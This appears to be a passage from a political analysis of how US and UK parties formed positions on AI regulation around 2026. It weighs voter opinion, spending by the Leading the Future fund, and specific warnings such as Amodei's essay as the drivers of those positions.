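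Even an unsuccessful fund may have influence, because a legislator who fears a $5 million attack may drop a bill before introducing it, and nobody can count such bills. The losses of 2026 should weaken that fear, but Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and intends to spend again in 2028.

### Opinion, money and events

Campaigning on data centres is the best evidence that parties follow voters, because campaigners in both parties knew what voters wanted and acted on it. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that in Colorado a group funded by Trump attacked a Democrat for supporting data centres, which Trump himself praises.

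This explanation fits frontier AI badly. Nearly three quarters of Republican voters put safety before innovation, but their party's leaders have not proposed a slowdown. In Britain, 72% would feel more comfortable with AI if there were laws on it, but Labour still has not published the bill it promised in 2024.

The best evidence that money influences party positions is how closely Leading the Future's aims match those of the Trump administration. But donors often support politicians who already agree with them. The timing also weakens the case that the fund shaped Republican policy, because House Republicans voted for a ten-year ban on state AI laws in May 2025, three months before the fund existed. Its founders may have had influence earlier by other means, which election spending would not show.

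Politicians probably changed their positions when they did because of specific warnings, more than because of a sudden change among voters. Amodei's warning won over the Republican Mike Rogers, and Andy Burnham made his strongest statement the day after the AI Security Institute wrote to him. Public opinion had moved much less. In a poll from late February and early March 2026, 57% of voters already thought the costs of AI outweighed the benefits, according to The Washington Times (2026). In September, 53% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

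This explanation doesn't account for why parties responded differently to the same event. Within two days of Amodei's essay, Hakeem Jeffries had called for urgency and Trump had rejected the warning. An incident can force a party to address AI, but its response depends heavily on its leaders' existing beliefs about business, regulation and China.
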